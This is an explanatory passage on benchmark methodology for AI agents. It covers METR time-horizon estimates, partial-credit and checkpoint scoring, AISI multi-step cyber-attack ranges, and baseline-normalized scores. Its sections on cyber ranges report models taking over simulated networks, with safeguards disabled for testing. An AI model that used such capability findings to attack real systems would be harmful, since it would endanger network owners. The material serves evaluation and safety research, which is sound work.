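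With only a few long tasks, the interval would be wide even if the slope were known. If the only evidence about an agent were its results on 31 unrelated tasks of about 12 hours, and it completed half of them, the standard error of its success rate would be 9 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, two standard errors in either direction would correspond to horizons of 3.4 and 42 hours. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, but its interval for Opus 4.6 was about as wide, from 5 to 66 hours.

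In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is nearly twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes entirely from extrapolating the curve. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite was still good enough to show that Mythos Preview was better than models with horizons of an hour or two, but not to determine whether the next model had a horizon of 20 hours or 50.

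An evaluator without enough long tasks has to rely on other evidence. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from the developer, Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. Such evidence may be enough to tell which model is stronger, but not to place them on a scale.

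### How much the analysis matters

As agents began to complete the longest tasks in the suite, estimates of their horizons became more sensitive to statistical choices. METR published an analysis of these choices in March 2026, after finding a mistake in its method. The fit had included a *regularisation* term that penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR had not meant this term to affect the results.

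For a strong agent, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon. The penalty flattened the curve through those tasks, so it reached 50% at a longer task length and made the horizon too long. For weak agents, most of the data come from tasks longer than the horizon, and the penalty tended to make the horizon too short. Correcting this reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that Opus 4.6 went from about 14.5 hours to about 12. METR has corrected the current numbers, but the size of the change shows how much a small difference in slope can affect estimates near the top rung.

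Even strong agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few seconds. METR tested how much such failures affect the fit by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

The table explains this odd result with two curves that roughly match the fits before and after the change. The slopes are illustrative.

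| Task length | h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | h = 9 hours, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91.1% | 96.8% |
| 1 hour | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| 4 hours | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| 12 hours | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| 30 hours | 36.6% | 24.2% |

The steeper curve gives the four-second task a failure chance of about 1 in 5,000. A failed run lowers the log-likelihood by −log(1 − p), which on the steeper curve is 8.5 for that task and 1.2 for a four-hour task. One slip on the four-second task therefore counts as much as about seven failures on four-hour tasks, so the fitted curve flattens, which raises the predicted chance of such a slip. The flatter curve also raises the predicted success rates on the longest tasks, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Removing the slips makes the fitted curve steep again.

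A careless error on a four-second task can make an agent look better at 12-hour tasks. This defect of the curve matters most for agents whose horizons are much longer than the easy tasks.

METR tried about ten other ways to estimate time horizons. One sets a minimum failure rate of 0.5% on every task, which limits the log-loss penalty for failing an easy task to about 5.3. Others use a curve that falls more gradually, minimise squared errors, or average the success rates on tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of 2. Among recent models, an alternative could lower the 50% horizon by as much as 35% or double the 80% horizon.

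METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the agent's results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each agent, as METR's standard method does, added more noise than information. Several other methods predicted nearly as well as the standard one, so the data give little reason to prefer a 12-hour horizon over a 9-hour one.

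The instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so developers could train on them by accident or on purpose. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A handful of tasks caused most of this fall. Opus 4.6 passed four of the five RE-Bench problems in 86% to 100% of its runs, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considers the results legitimate because Opus 4.6 also did very well on other optimisation tasks. If so, the 12-hour estimate reflects a real strength, but that strength has a large effect on the estimate because several of the longest tasks test it. A suite with fewer optimisation problems would have given a lower estimate for the same model.

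METR also tried to correct for noise in the human times. Its best guess was that the correction lowers the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the 50% horizons of recent models and raise their 80% horizons. The results generally stay within METR's confidence intervals, largely because the intervals are wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

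### Whether human time is an even scale

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 re-analysis. They started from the version with one slope for all agents, which can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

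where α is the agent's ability. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. The spline may bend but never goes down, so a longer task can't be easier on average. All agents share the same spline, which lets the fit combine the evidence from 26 systems. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each agent, without an improvement in its predictions.

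Their second version also gives every task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

The two added effects let some two-hour tasks be harder than others and let tasks in the same family resemble each other. This version also accounts for agreement between repeated runs, so it no longer counts eight runs of one task as eight separate pieces of evidence.

The fitted spline, which converts human time to AI difficulty as described in the previous section, is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

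Nguyen and Fithian tested their versions by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both versions did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring a forecast with three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly models from the time of GPT-4. Some of these agents' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the curves nearly coincided, so the flat stretch affects the chart's older points more than its latest ones.

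It may also explain part of the drop in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR enlarged its suite. Both estimates are in the flat stretch, where a small change in success rates produces a large change in the horizon.

The re-analysis gives METR's chart some unexpected support. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second version to minutes and found them almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match). Their own horizons, which use the spline to convert ability back into human time, were visibly further from METR's. So METR's chart appears to rank and space the agents well by ability, even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

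This agreement depends on the suite. Here the flat stretch covers a small part of the range, and each agent's ability estimate uses its results on all the tasks. If the relation between time and difficulty were much more uneven, a straight-line fit would no longer estimate ability well. The line may not continue beyond 30 hours, so a designer who adds longer tasks has to check the relation again. In some fields the relation is very weak. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. A time horizon in such a field would be close to meaningless, even with a carefully fitted curve.

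### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues extended the measure in November 2026 with much longer tasks and work that depends on judgment. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest agents, including GPT-6 Astra, now have horizons of about a working week. This is longer than any task in the January suite and more than the 24 hours the METR staff member had expected agents to handle by the end of the year. Earlier in the year, METR could say only that the best agent's horizon was at least 16 hours.

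The difficulty of the new, longest tasks is measured less reliably than that of the shorter ones, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If these are as noisy as the estimates in the older suite, a task that METR rates at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Independent errors partly cancel over many tasks. But if researchers generally overestimate how long big projects take, all the longest horizons will be too high, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't correct them.

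METR also gave agents tasks for which no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still improved on the design task. A year earlier, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", but it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR still had no use for the designs, so a model can evidently be above this bar without producing work that an expert would adopt. A pass/fail score based on usefulness would have been zero in both years, hiding the improvement.

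These results come from too few tasks to fit a curve or estimate a rate of progress. One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. METR's older suite therefore favours the kind of work that this training improves most.

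Figures from AI developers suggest that the gap also exists in everyday work. Faisal reports that OpenAI found its models less successful on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original suite. The author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate 80% horizons on real work. He got about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher.

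That comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The companies' tasks and METR's differ in how clear the instructions are and in what counts as success, and the 80% horizon is the less stable of METR's two numbers. But a factor of 30 or 40 is far larger than any difference the choice of curve produces. A sample of a company's own tasks is a better guide to what an agent will do there than a more precise horizon on METR's tasks.

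### Which conclusions hold

The most secure finding is that horizons have grown exponentially. If the human time for every task were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would not change. Other errors do not cancel exactly, but they are small compared with a rise from a few minutes to many hours. The growth rate hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

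Large differences between agents are also reliable. METR's intervals reflect how results might vary with a new set of tasks, but two agents tested on the same suite attempt the same tasks, so many errors affect both. But a few tasks that suit one agent can lengthen its horizon without much changing those of other agents, as with Opus 4.6.

The number of hours is much less certain. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times and found that the confidence intervals became 14% wider, but that covers only random error. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A published horizon of 12 hours could then mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours. It is safer to describe such an agent as able to do many tasks that take a person a working day than to rely on the 12-hour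 figure.

One possible error could also change the growth rate. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, the human times for those tasks are shorter than an average tester would have needed. This would compress the top of the ladder, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the published data and has asked METR for the necessary information.

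## Giving credit for the steps an agent completes

METR bases its time horizons on passes and failures, so an agent that completes most of a 12-hour task before going wrong gets the same zero as one that gives up in the first minute. Designers can tell such runs apart with *checkpoints*, intermediate results that a verifier checks for. They must decide where to place the checkpoints and how much credit each one earns.

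### From a write-up to a list of checkpoints

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepRed, a benchmark of ten capture-the-flag challenges designed for agents that rarely complete such challenges. The ten are only of low to moderate difficulty, but in preliminary tests no agent captured the final flag in any of them, so pass/fail scoring would have given every agent a zero.

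Each challenge has a public write-up by someone who solved it, describing the solution from start to finish. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used these write-ups as reference solutions and divided each into a sequence of yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service on the target machine, recovering a password or gaining administrator access. A checkpoint specifies a result, so an agent can earn credit using a different tool from the one in the write-up. The score for a run is the number of checkpoints the agent reached.

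Finding out which checkpoints a run reached requires reading its log, the record of every command and response. Human raters needed several hours per log at first and just under an hour with practice. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore had one language model summarise each log and a second judge which checkpoints the summary showed. The judge cannot recognise a checkpoint if the summary omits the evidence for it. They measured agreement with human raters by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best pair of models reached 0.72, close to the 0.78 that human raters reached with one another. But all four pairs that used Grok 4.1 Fast to write the summaries scored below zero. The summaries caused the low scores, since the same model reached 0.71 when it judged another model's summaries.

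GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, four other models reached 20–22%, and the weakest of the ten reached 5%. The checkpoints clearly separate the best model from the weakest, but they don't establish an order among the four models at 20–22%, whose intervals overlap.

Checkpoints taken from a write-up also miss whatever it leaves out. The writer may skip a step, merge several into one sentence or describe only one of several possible solutions. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges with a single solution path, and they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each path when a challenge has several. A designer should also give full credit to any run that achieves the final goal, because an agent that finds a shortcut may miss half the checkpoints.

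### How much each checkpoint is worth

If every step has equal weight, the score depends on how finely the designer divides the work, because splitting one step into two doubles its value. Designers who want more control can set the weights themselves.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) assign a weight to each subtask by hand. In one task, the agent must fix a program that makes too many database queries. It earns 25% of the credit for finding the cause, 35% for a fix that reduces the queries, 20% for keeping the data intact and 20% for passing the tests. The credit for intact data should depend on making a fix, since an agent that changes nothing also leaves the data intact.

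PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, arranges its requirements in a tree. The whole paper is at the top, its main parts are the branches, and the individual requirements are the leaves. A judge marks each leaf as met or not met, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The designer can manage the weights for thousands of requirements because each one only has to be compared with the few others under the same branch.

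TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work in a simulated software company, reserves half the credit for completing the whole task:

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the run earned every point and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a run on the database task finds the cause, reduces the queries and keeps the data intact, but fails the tests. We score it with a tree that gives diagnosis a weight of 1 and repair a weight of 3. Repair has three leaves: fewer queries (weight 2), intact data (1) and passing tests (1). The run meets the first two, so it scores 75% on repair. The table gives its total score under each rule.

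| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score | Points gained by also passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass | One check failed | 0% | 100 |
| Half reserved for completion | 0.5 × 3/4 | 37.5% | 62.5 |
| Equal weights | 3/4 | 75% | 25 |
| Hand-set weights | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.20 | 80% | 20 |
| Weighted tree | (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.75) / 4 | 81.3% | 18.8 |

The same work earns anything from 0% to 81%, so a partial score of 60% on one benchmark doesn't mean the same as 60% on another.

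Reserving half the credit for completion never changes the order of two incomplete runs of the same task, but it can change the order of agents. Suppose agent X completes four tasks out of ten and no steps of the other six, while agent Y completes half the steps of all ten. With equal weights for each step, Y leads by 50% to 40%. With half the credit reserved, X leads by 40% to 25%. Equal weights are better for detecting early progress on tasks that no agent can finish, while reserving credit is better for finding out which agent can finish work unaided.

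A task's most important requirement may need a large weight. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, asked agents to review a scientific manuscript with fabricated data, in which every result ended in the same decimal digit. Nearly every agent found minor flaws but missed the fabrication. If such a task had six equally weighted checks, an agent that missed only the fabrication would still score 83%.

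Designers can also group small checks into larger checkpoints and choose the level at which to give credit. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) does this for 110 tasks in which agents search the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An average task has about 25 checks in six checkpoints. Let C be the number of checkpoints in a task, Sⱼ the number of checks in checkpoint j, and kⱼ the number of those checks the run passes. The table shows three of the seven agents they tested.

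| What earns credit | Task score | Perplexity Comet | GPT-5.5, text only | Claude Opus 4.7, with screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task | 1 if every kⱼ = Sⱼ, otherwise 0 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole checkpoints | Share of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ | 35.4% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| Parts of checkpoints | (1/C) Σ kⱼ/Sⱼ | 70.0% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Single checks | Σ kⱼ / Σ Sⱼ | 64.7% | 38.0% | 39.1% |

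Comet leads under every rule. It completed three whole tasks, and the other six agents completed none. The order of the two weaker agents in the table depends on the rule. GPT-5.5 completes more whole checkpoints, while Opus 4.7 scores about one point higher on single checks, a difference too small to matter on 110 tasks. Still, a designer should choose the rule before seeing any results, because a later choice could favour one agent.

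### A 32-step network range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over. AISI builds each range as a sequence of steps, starting with initial access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI reports how many each agent completes.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed the range, so all seven would have scored zero on a pass/fail measure. The number of steps completed, though, rose with each generation of models. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run, which had a higher token limit, completed 22 steps.

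The first full completions came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished 3 of its 10 runs.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 runs |

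AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

The step count showed early that agents were improving, but it would have been a poor predictor of the first completion. At 10 million tokens, the average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months. At that rate, reaching 32 steps would have taken another four years. Instead, a stronger model with a higher token limit produced the first completions two months later.

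A straight line would have been misleading even without a change of limit. Suppose the agent completes each of the 32 steps with probability p and a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then p + p² + … + p³², and the chance of finishing is p³². Raising p from 91.2% to 97.6% raises the average from 9.8 steps to 22 and the chance of finishing from 5% to 46%, so a modest improvement at each step can make completion much more common.

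On the real range, the three completed runs of Mythos Preview account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only two more than the average for Opus 4.6. Most of the improvement in the average came from the runs that reached the end. Ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would also average 22, so the distribution of runs matters as well as their average.

### Why equal steps are not equally hard

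The best run before April completed 22 of the range's 32 steps, or 69%, but AISI estimated that those 22 would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. They average 16 minutes each, while the remaining ten average 48. If AISI had weighted the steps by expert time, the run would have scored 43%.

Time weights also have problems. AISI later raised its estimate of the expert time for the whole range from 14 hours to 20, and human time is an imperfect guide to what agents find hard. An unweighted step count avoids these estimates and is enough to show which of two agents got further through the range, but an agent that completes twice as many steps is not necessarily twice as capable.

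The order of the steps also limits what the score can measure, because an agent that gets stuck early earns no credit for later steps, whether or not it could do them. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps. The most recent models in the February comparison averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range, but AISI warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. Testing the later steps separately would require runs that start partway through.

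AISI designed The Last Ones around a known route, but it built Zero Energy, its hardest range, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error had given them extra starting access.

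When only full solutions count, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0% on this range and both Astra models score 100%. These scores can't show how close Sol came or which Astra model is better. Partial credit would help with the first question, but the range has no planned route to divide into steps. The successful models found routes that AISI had not deliberately created, so checkpoints based on a designer's solution could have missed their progress. A range of this kind needs checkpoints that every successful attack must reach.

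### Whether partial credit changes the ranking

Krsteski and colleagues re-scored existing runs on the three benchmarks in their collection that had several verifier results per task. The first section described the results for HarveyAI-Lab, a legal benchmark. The other two are TheAgentCompany and τ²-bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated users. Partial credit here is the share of checks that a run passes. The last column compares how partial credit and the all-pass rule rank the agents, where 1 means the same order.

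| Benchmark | Agents | Checks per task (average) | Runs passing all checks | Mean partial credit | Runs passing at least half | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 60 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 0.975 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 3.1 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |

The scores change a great deal, but the order of the agents hardly changes. With five agents, a correlation of 0.975 results when one rule ties two agents, the other separates them, and no pair changes places. The tie almost certainly came from the all-pass rule. If each agent attempted each of the 1,000 tasks once, a 0.17% success rate is only eight or nine successful runs across all five agents, too few to rank them with any confidence. Partial credit therefore produced nearly the same ranking from far more evidence.

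The number of checks limits how much detail partial credit can add. On HarveyAI-Lab, 8.2% of runs failed but passed at least 80% of their checks, nearly 50 times the share that passed every check. τ²-bench had no such runs, but this is weak evidence about the agents. A failed run can pass 80% of its checks only if the task has at least five, and most τ²-bench tasks have one or two.

TheAgentCompany's own formula gives equal weight to the share of points earned and to full completion, so its mean score over many runs would be halfway between the two scores in the table, mean partial credit and the all-pass rate. If every check were worth the same number of points, that mean would be 24.6%.

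Failed runs can also earn substantial partial credit. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported results for 20 agents on 82 research tasks with about six tests each. Depending on the agent, failed runs passed an average of 52% to 66% of their tests. By this measure, many failures were close to success, though flawed work may pass some tests.

Here the two rules agree less closely. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between the share of tests passed and the share of tasks completed is about 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks third on tests passed but seventh on tasks completed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranks fourth and second. Their gap in tasks completed is 5.7 points, about one standard error if the runs are independent, so chance could explain why their order changes. Claude Opus 4.7 leads on both measures.

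Together, these results are a reason to report both scores. Krsteski and colleagues recommend also publishing the individual verifier results, so that others can apply a different scoring rule without paying for new runs.

### Estimating a rare success from its stages

Some evaluators need the chance of full success even when it is too small to observe directly. For a dangerous task, a success rate of one in a thousand may matter, since someone could run the agent thousands of times. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating this chance from the stages of the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, simplify the method to

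P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁),

where Mᵢ means that the agent has completed stage i, and each later factor is the chance of completing a stage given that the one before it is complete. To measure that chance, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already completed the earlier stages. The starting point can be a human-written solution to those stages or the result of a run in which an agent completed them.

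Suppose a task has four stages and the agent completes each one 20% of the time. It then completes the whole task in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of runs. An evaluator who does 400 full runs has a 53% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 100 times, the standard error for each stage is 4 percentage points, and multiplying the four success rates gives an estimate of 0.16% for the whole task, with a standard error of about 0.06 points. The runs are also shorter, because each covers only one stage.

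This method works if the agent can succeed only by completing those stages in that order. Højmark and colleagues tested this assumption on ten tasks, which they chose to suit the method because their steps depend on one another. Most came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. For each task, they compared the stage estimate with the success rate in 100 complete runs.

When a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right answer at every stage in order, the success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on just one of the ten tasks. When every run with a correct final answer counted, it fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low.

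The agents had sometimes reached the answer by another route. In the four-stage example, suppose the agent also succeeds in 1% of runs by skipping the second stage. Its true success rate is then about 1.2%, but the estimate remains 0.16%. More runs per stage would narrow the interval without correcting this error. The error is likely to be larger in complex work, which has more possible routes. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the faults in any order.

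Phuong and colleagues proposed a second method for tasks with stages that the agent can't complete alone. At each step, the model suggests several actions. A human expert goes through them, starting with the one the model gave the highest probability, and picks the first that seems useful. If the expert picks suggestion number i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 / (i(i + 1)), so even picking the first suggestion halves the estimate. An agent whose first suggestion is right at all ten steps of a task gets an estimate of 0.1%, although it might succeed nearly every time without help. Højmark and colleagues found that this method's estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the actual success rates.

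In a safety evaluation, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate because it can make a dangerous agent look harmless. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting methods for simulating rare events from engineering and science. Until such methods are available for agents, evaluators can use stage estimates to find where an agent gets stuck, but should not rely on a low estimate to rule out full success.

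## Scoring a result against a baseline and a reference solution

Some tasks have no final checkpoint, because a better result is nearly always possible. The verifier for such a task measures a quantity, J, such as a program's running time, a forecast's accuracy or a building's cost. A benchmark cannot average seconds with dollars, so it first converts each quantity to a common scale. The baseline's result, J_base, and the reference solution's result, J_ref, define that scale.

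### The linear score and its origin in games

The simplest conversion is the linear normalized score:

s = (J − J_base) / (J_ref − J_base).

A result's score is (result − baseline) / (reference − baseline), so the baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and a result halfway between them scores 0.5. The formula also works when lower is better. If the baseline makes 40 errors, the reference makes 10 and the agent makes 16, the agent scores (16 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.8.

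Researchers first needed such a score for video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a platform for testing agents on Atari games, each of which has its own points system, and compared several pairs of anchors for normalizing scores. Dividing by a random player's score failed on Freeway, where random play earns almost nothing, so agents with 10 to 20 points got normalized scores in the thousands. Using the worst and best tested algorithms as anchors kept every score between 0 and 1, but then the best algorithm scored 1 even on Venture, where no algorithm came close to a human player.

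*From Pixels to Actions*, a 2015 Google Research article on an agent that learned Atari games from the screen image, set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%. This scale became the human-normalized score. The 100% mark depends on who plays and how hard they try, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* had already warned that people often play without trying to maximise their points. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used a stricter standard, calling an agent superhuman on a game only if it beat the human record.

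In 2024, METR's RE-Bench applied the same idea to AI research engineering, scoring the starting solution 0 and a reference solution 1. The linear form is still common. *Agentick* (2026) uses it on 37 decision-making tasks, scoring a random agent 0 and a hand-written program, called an oracle, 1. The oracle is not always optimal on tasks with random events, so an agent can score above 1.

### One task under five rules

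Suppose an agent has to speed up a program. The starting version has a speed of 1× and the reference solution has a speed of 4×. Four runs of the agent reach 2×, 4×, 8× and 64×. The table gives their scores under five rules, where v is the speed.

| Rule | Formula | 2× | 4× | 8× | 64× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | (v − 1) / 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 2.33 | 21 |
| Capped linear | min(1, (v − 1) / 3) | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
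| Runtime saved | 1 − 1/v | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Log-ratio | log v / log 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Log-ratio clipped at 3 | min(3, log v / log 4) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Under the linear rule, the 64× run earns as much as 21 runs that match the reference. Capping the score removes this imbalance but gives the last three runs the same score, even though the fastest of them is 16 times as fast as the slowest.

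Designers often accept that loss to keep a few tasks from dominating the results. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning the settings of machine-learning programs, limits its linear score to between −1 and 1. The limit reduces the influence of tasks on which the two anchors are close together. A negative score shows that the agent made the result worse.

The linear score also depends on whether the tester records speed or runtime. With runtime, the anchors are 1 and 0.25, and the linear scores of the same four runs become 0.67, 1, 1.17 and 1.31. The fastest run therefore scores 21 when measured by speed and 1.31 when measured by runtime. The log-ratio score is the same for both, because inverting a ratio changes the sign of its logarithm, and the sign changes in the numerator and denominator cancel.

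*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the runtime-saved rule for 32 programs from scientific computing. The agent gets eight hours per program, and its score is max(0, 1 − T/B), where B is the baseline's runtime and T is the new runtime. An incorrect program scores zero. The 16 agents produced correct programs in 472 of 512 runs, so most of the spread in their average scores, from 25.5% to 67.4%, comes from speed. This rule needs no reference solution, and no single task can add more than 1/32 to the average. However, it separates large speedups poorly, since going from an 8× to a 64× speedup adds only 0.11 to a task's score.

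MLS-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, leaves more room there by placing the best existing method at 0.5 instead of 1. *JANUS* (2026), which adopts this rule, gives the formula for metrics with a known upper limit:

s = x^γ, where x = (J − J_worst) / (J_limit − J_worst).

J_worst is the result of the weakest existing method, and the designer picks γ so that the best existing method scores 0.5. Suppose the weakest method is 60% accurate, the best is 90% and the limit is 100%. The best method has x = 0.75, so γ = log 0.5 / log 0.75 = 2.41. An agent with 95% accuracy has x = 0.875 and scores 0.72. If scores were capped at the best method's result, the agent and the best method would both score 1.

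### Deriving the logarithm

Dong and colleagues derive the log-ratio from two requirements. The first is that the score should not depend on the unit of measurement. Switching from seconds to milliseconds multiplies both J and J_base by 1,000 and leaves only their ratio unchanged, so the score has to be a function f of x = J / J_base.

The second requirement is that credit should add up when improvements combine. If one change makes a program twice as fast and another makes it four times as fast again, the program ends up eight times as fast. The credit for 8× should then equal the credit for 2× plus the credit for 4×. In general,

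f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).

To solve this, write x = e^u and define g(u) = f(e^u). The requirement becomes g(u + v) = g(u) + g(v). It follows that g(2u) = 2g(u), g(u/2) = g(u)/2, and so on for every fraction. If g is continuous, the same must hold for every real number, so g(u) = ku for some constant k, and f(x) = k log x. Giving the reference a score of 1 fixes k:

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base).

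In the example every doubling is worth 0.5, and the 64× run, which is six doublings, scores 3.

The second requirement is a value judgment that a reasonable person could reject. If the original program takes an hour, the first doubling of speed saves 30 minutes and the sixth saves less than one. Someone who pays for the computer time would prefer the runtime-saved score. The log-ratio is a better measure of the agent's skill if later doublings are at least as hard to find as the first.

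The log-ratio also makes sense only for a quantity whose ratios have one clear meaning. Accuracy doesn't qualify, because accuracy and error rate describe the same result but have different ratios. If the baseline is 90% accurate, the reference 99% and the agent 95%, the log-ratio is 0.57 when computed from accuracy and 0.30 when computed from the error rate. The linear score is 0.56 either way. Dong and colleagues recommend the linear score for quantities without a natural zero, which include many metrics in machine-learning contests.

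### What the clip prevents

The full score that Dong and colleagues propose is

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

G is 1 if the result passes the validity checks and 0 if it doesn't, so a fast program with wrong output scores zero. The max gives a score of zero to results worse than the baseline. In the example, the min clips scores at 3, which a run reaches at 4³ = 64×, so a run at 256× scores 3 instead of 4.

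The clip limits the effect of tasks whose reference solution barely beats the baseline. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up real code repositories, one expert's solution is 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed of that program would get an unclipped log-ratio of log 2 / log 1.001, or 693. Dong and colleagues calculate that this one task, out of 498, would make up a third of the total score. With the clip, no task can add more than 3/n to an average over n tasks.

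Clipping scores at three is a convention. Runs beyond the clip all get the same score, as they would with a cap, but such ties are rare if the reference solution is good. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find, 4% of runs reached the clip.

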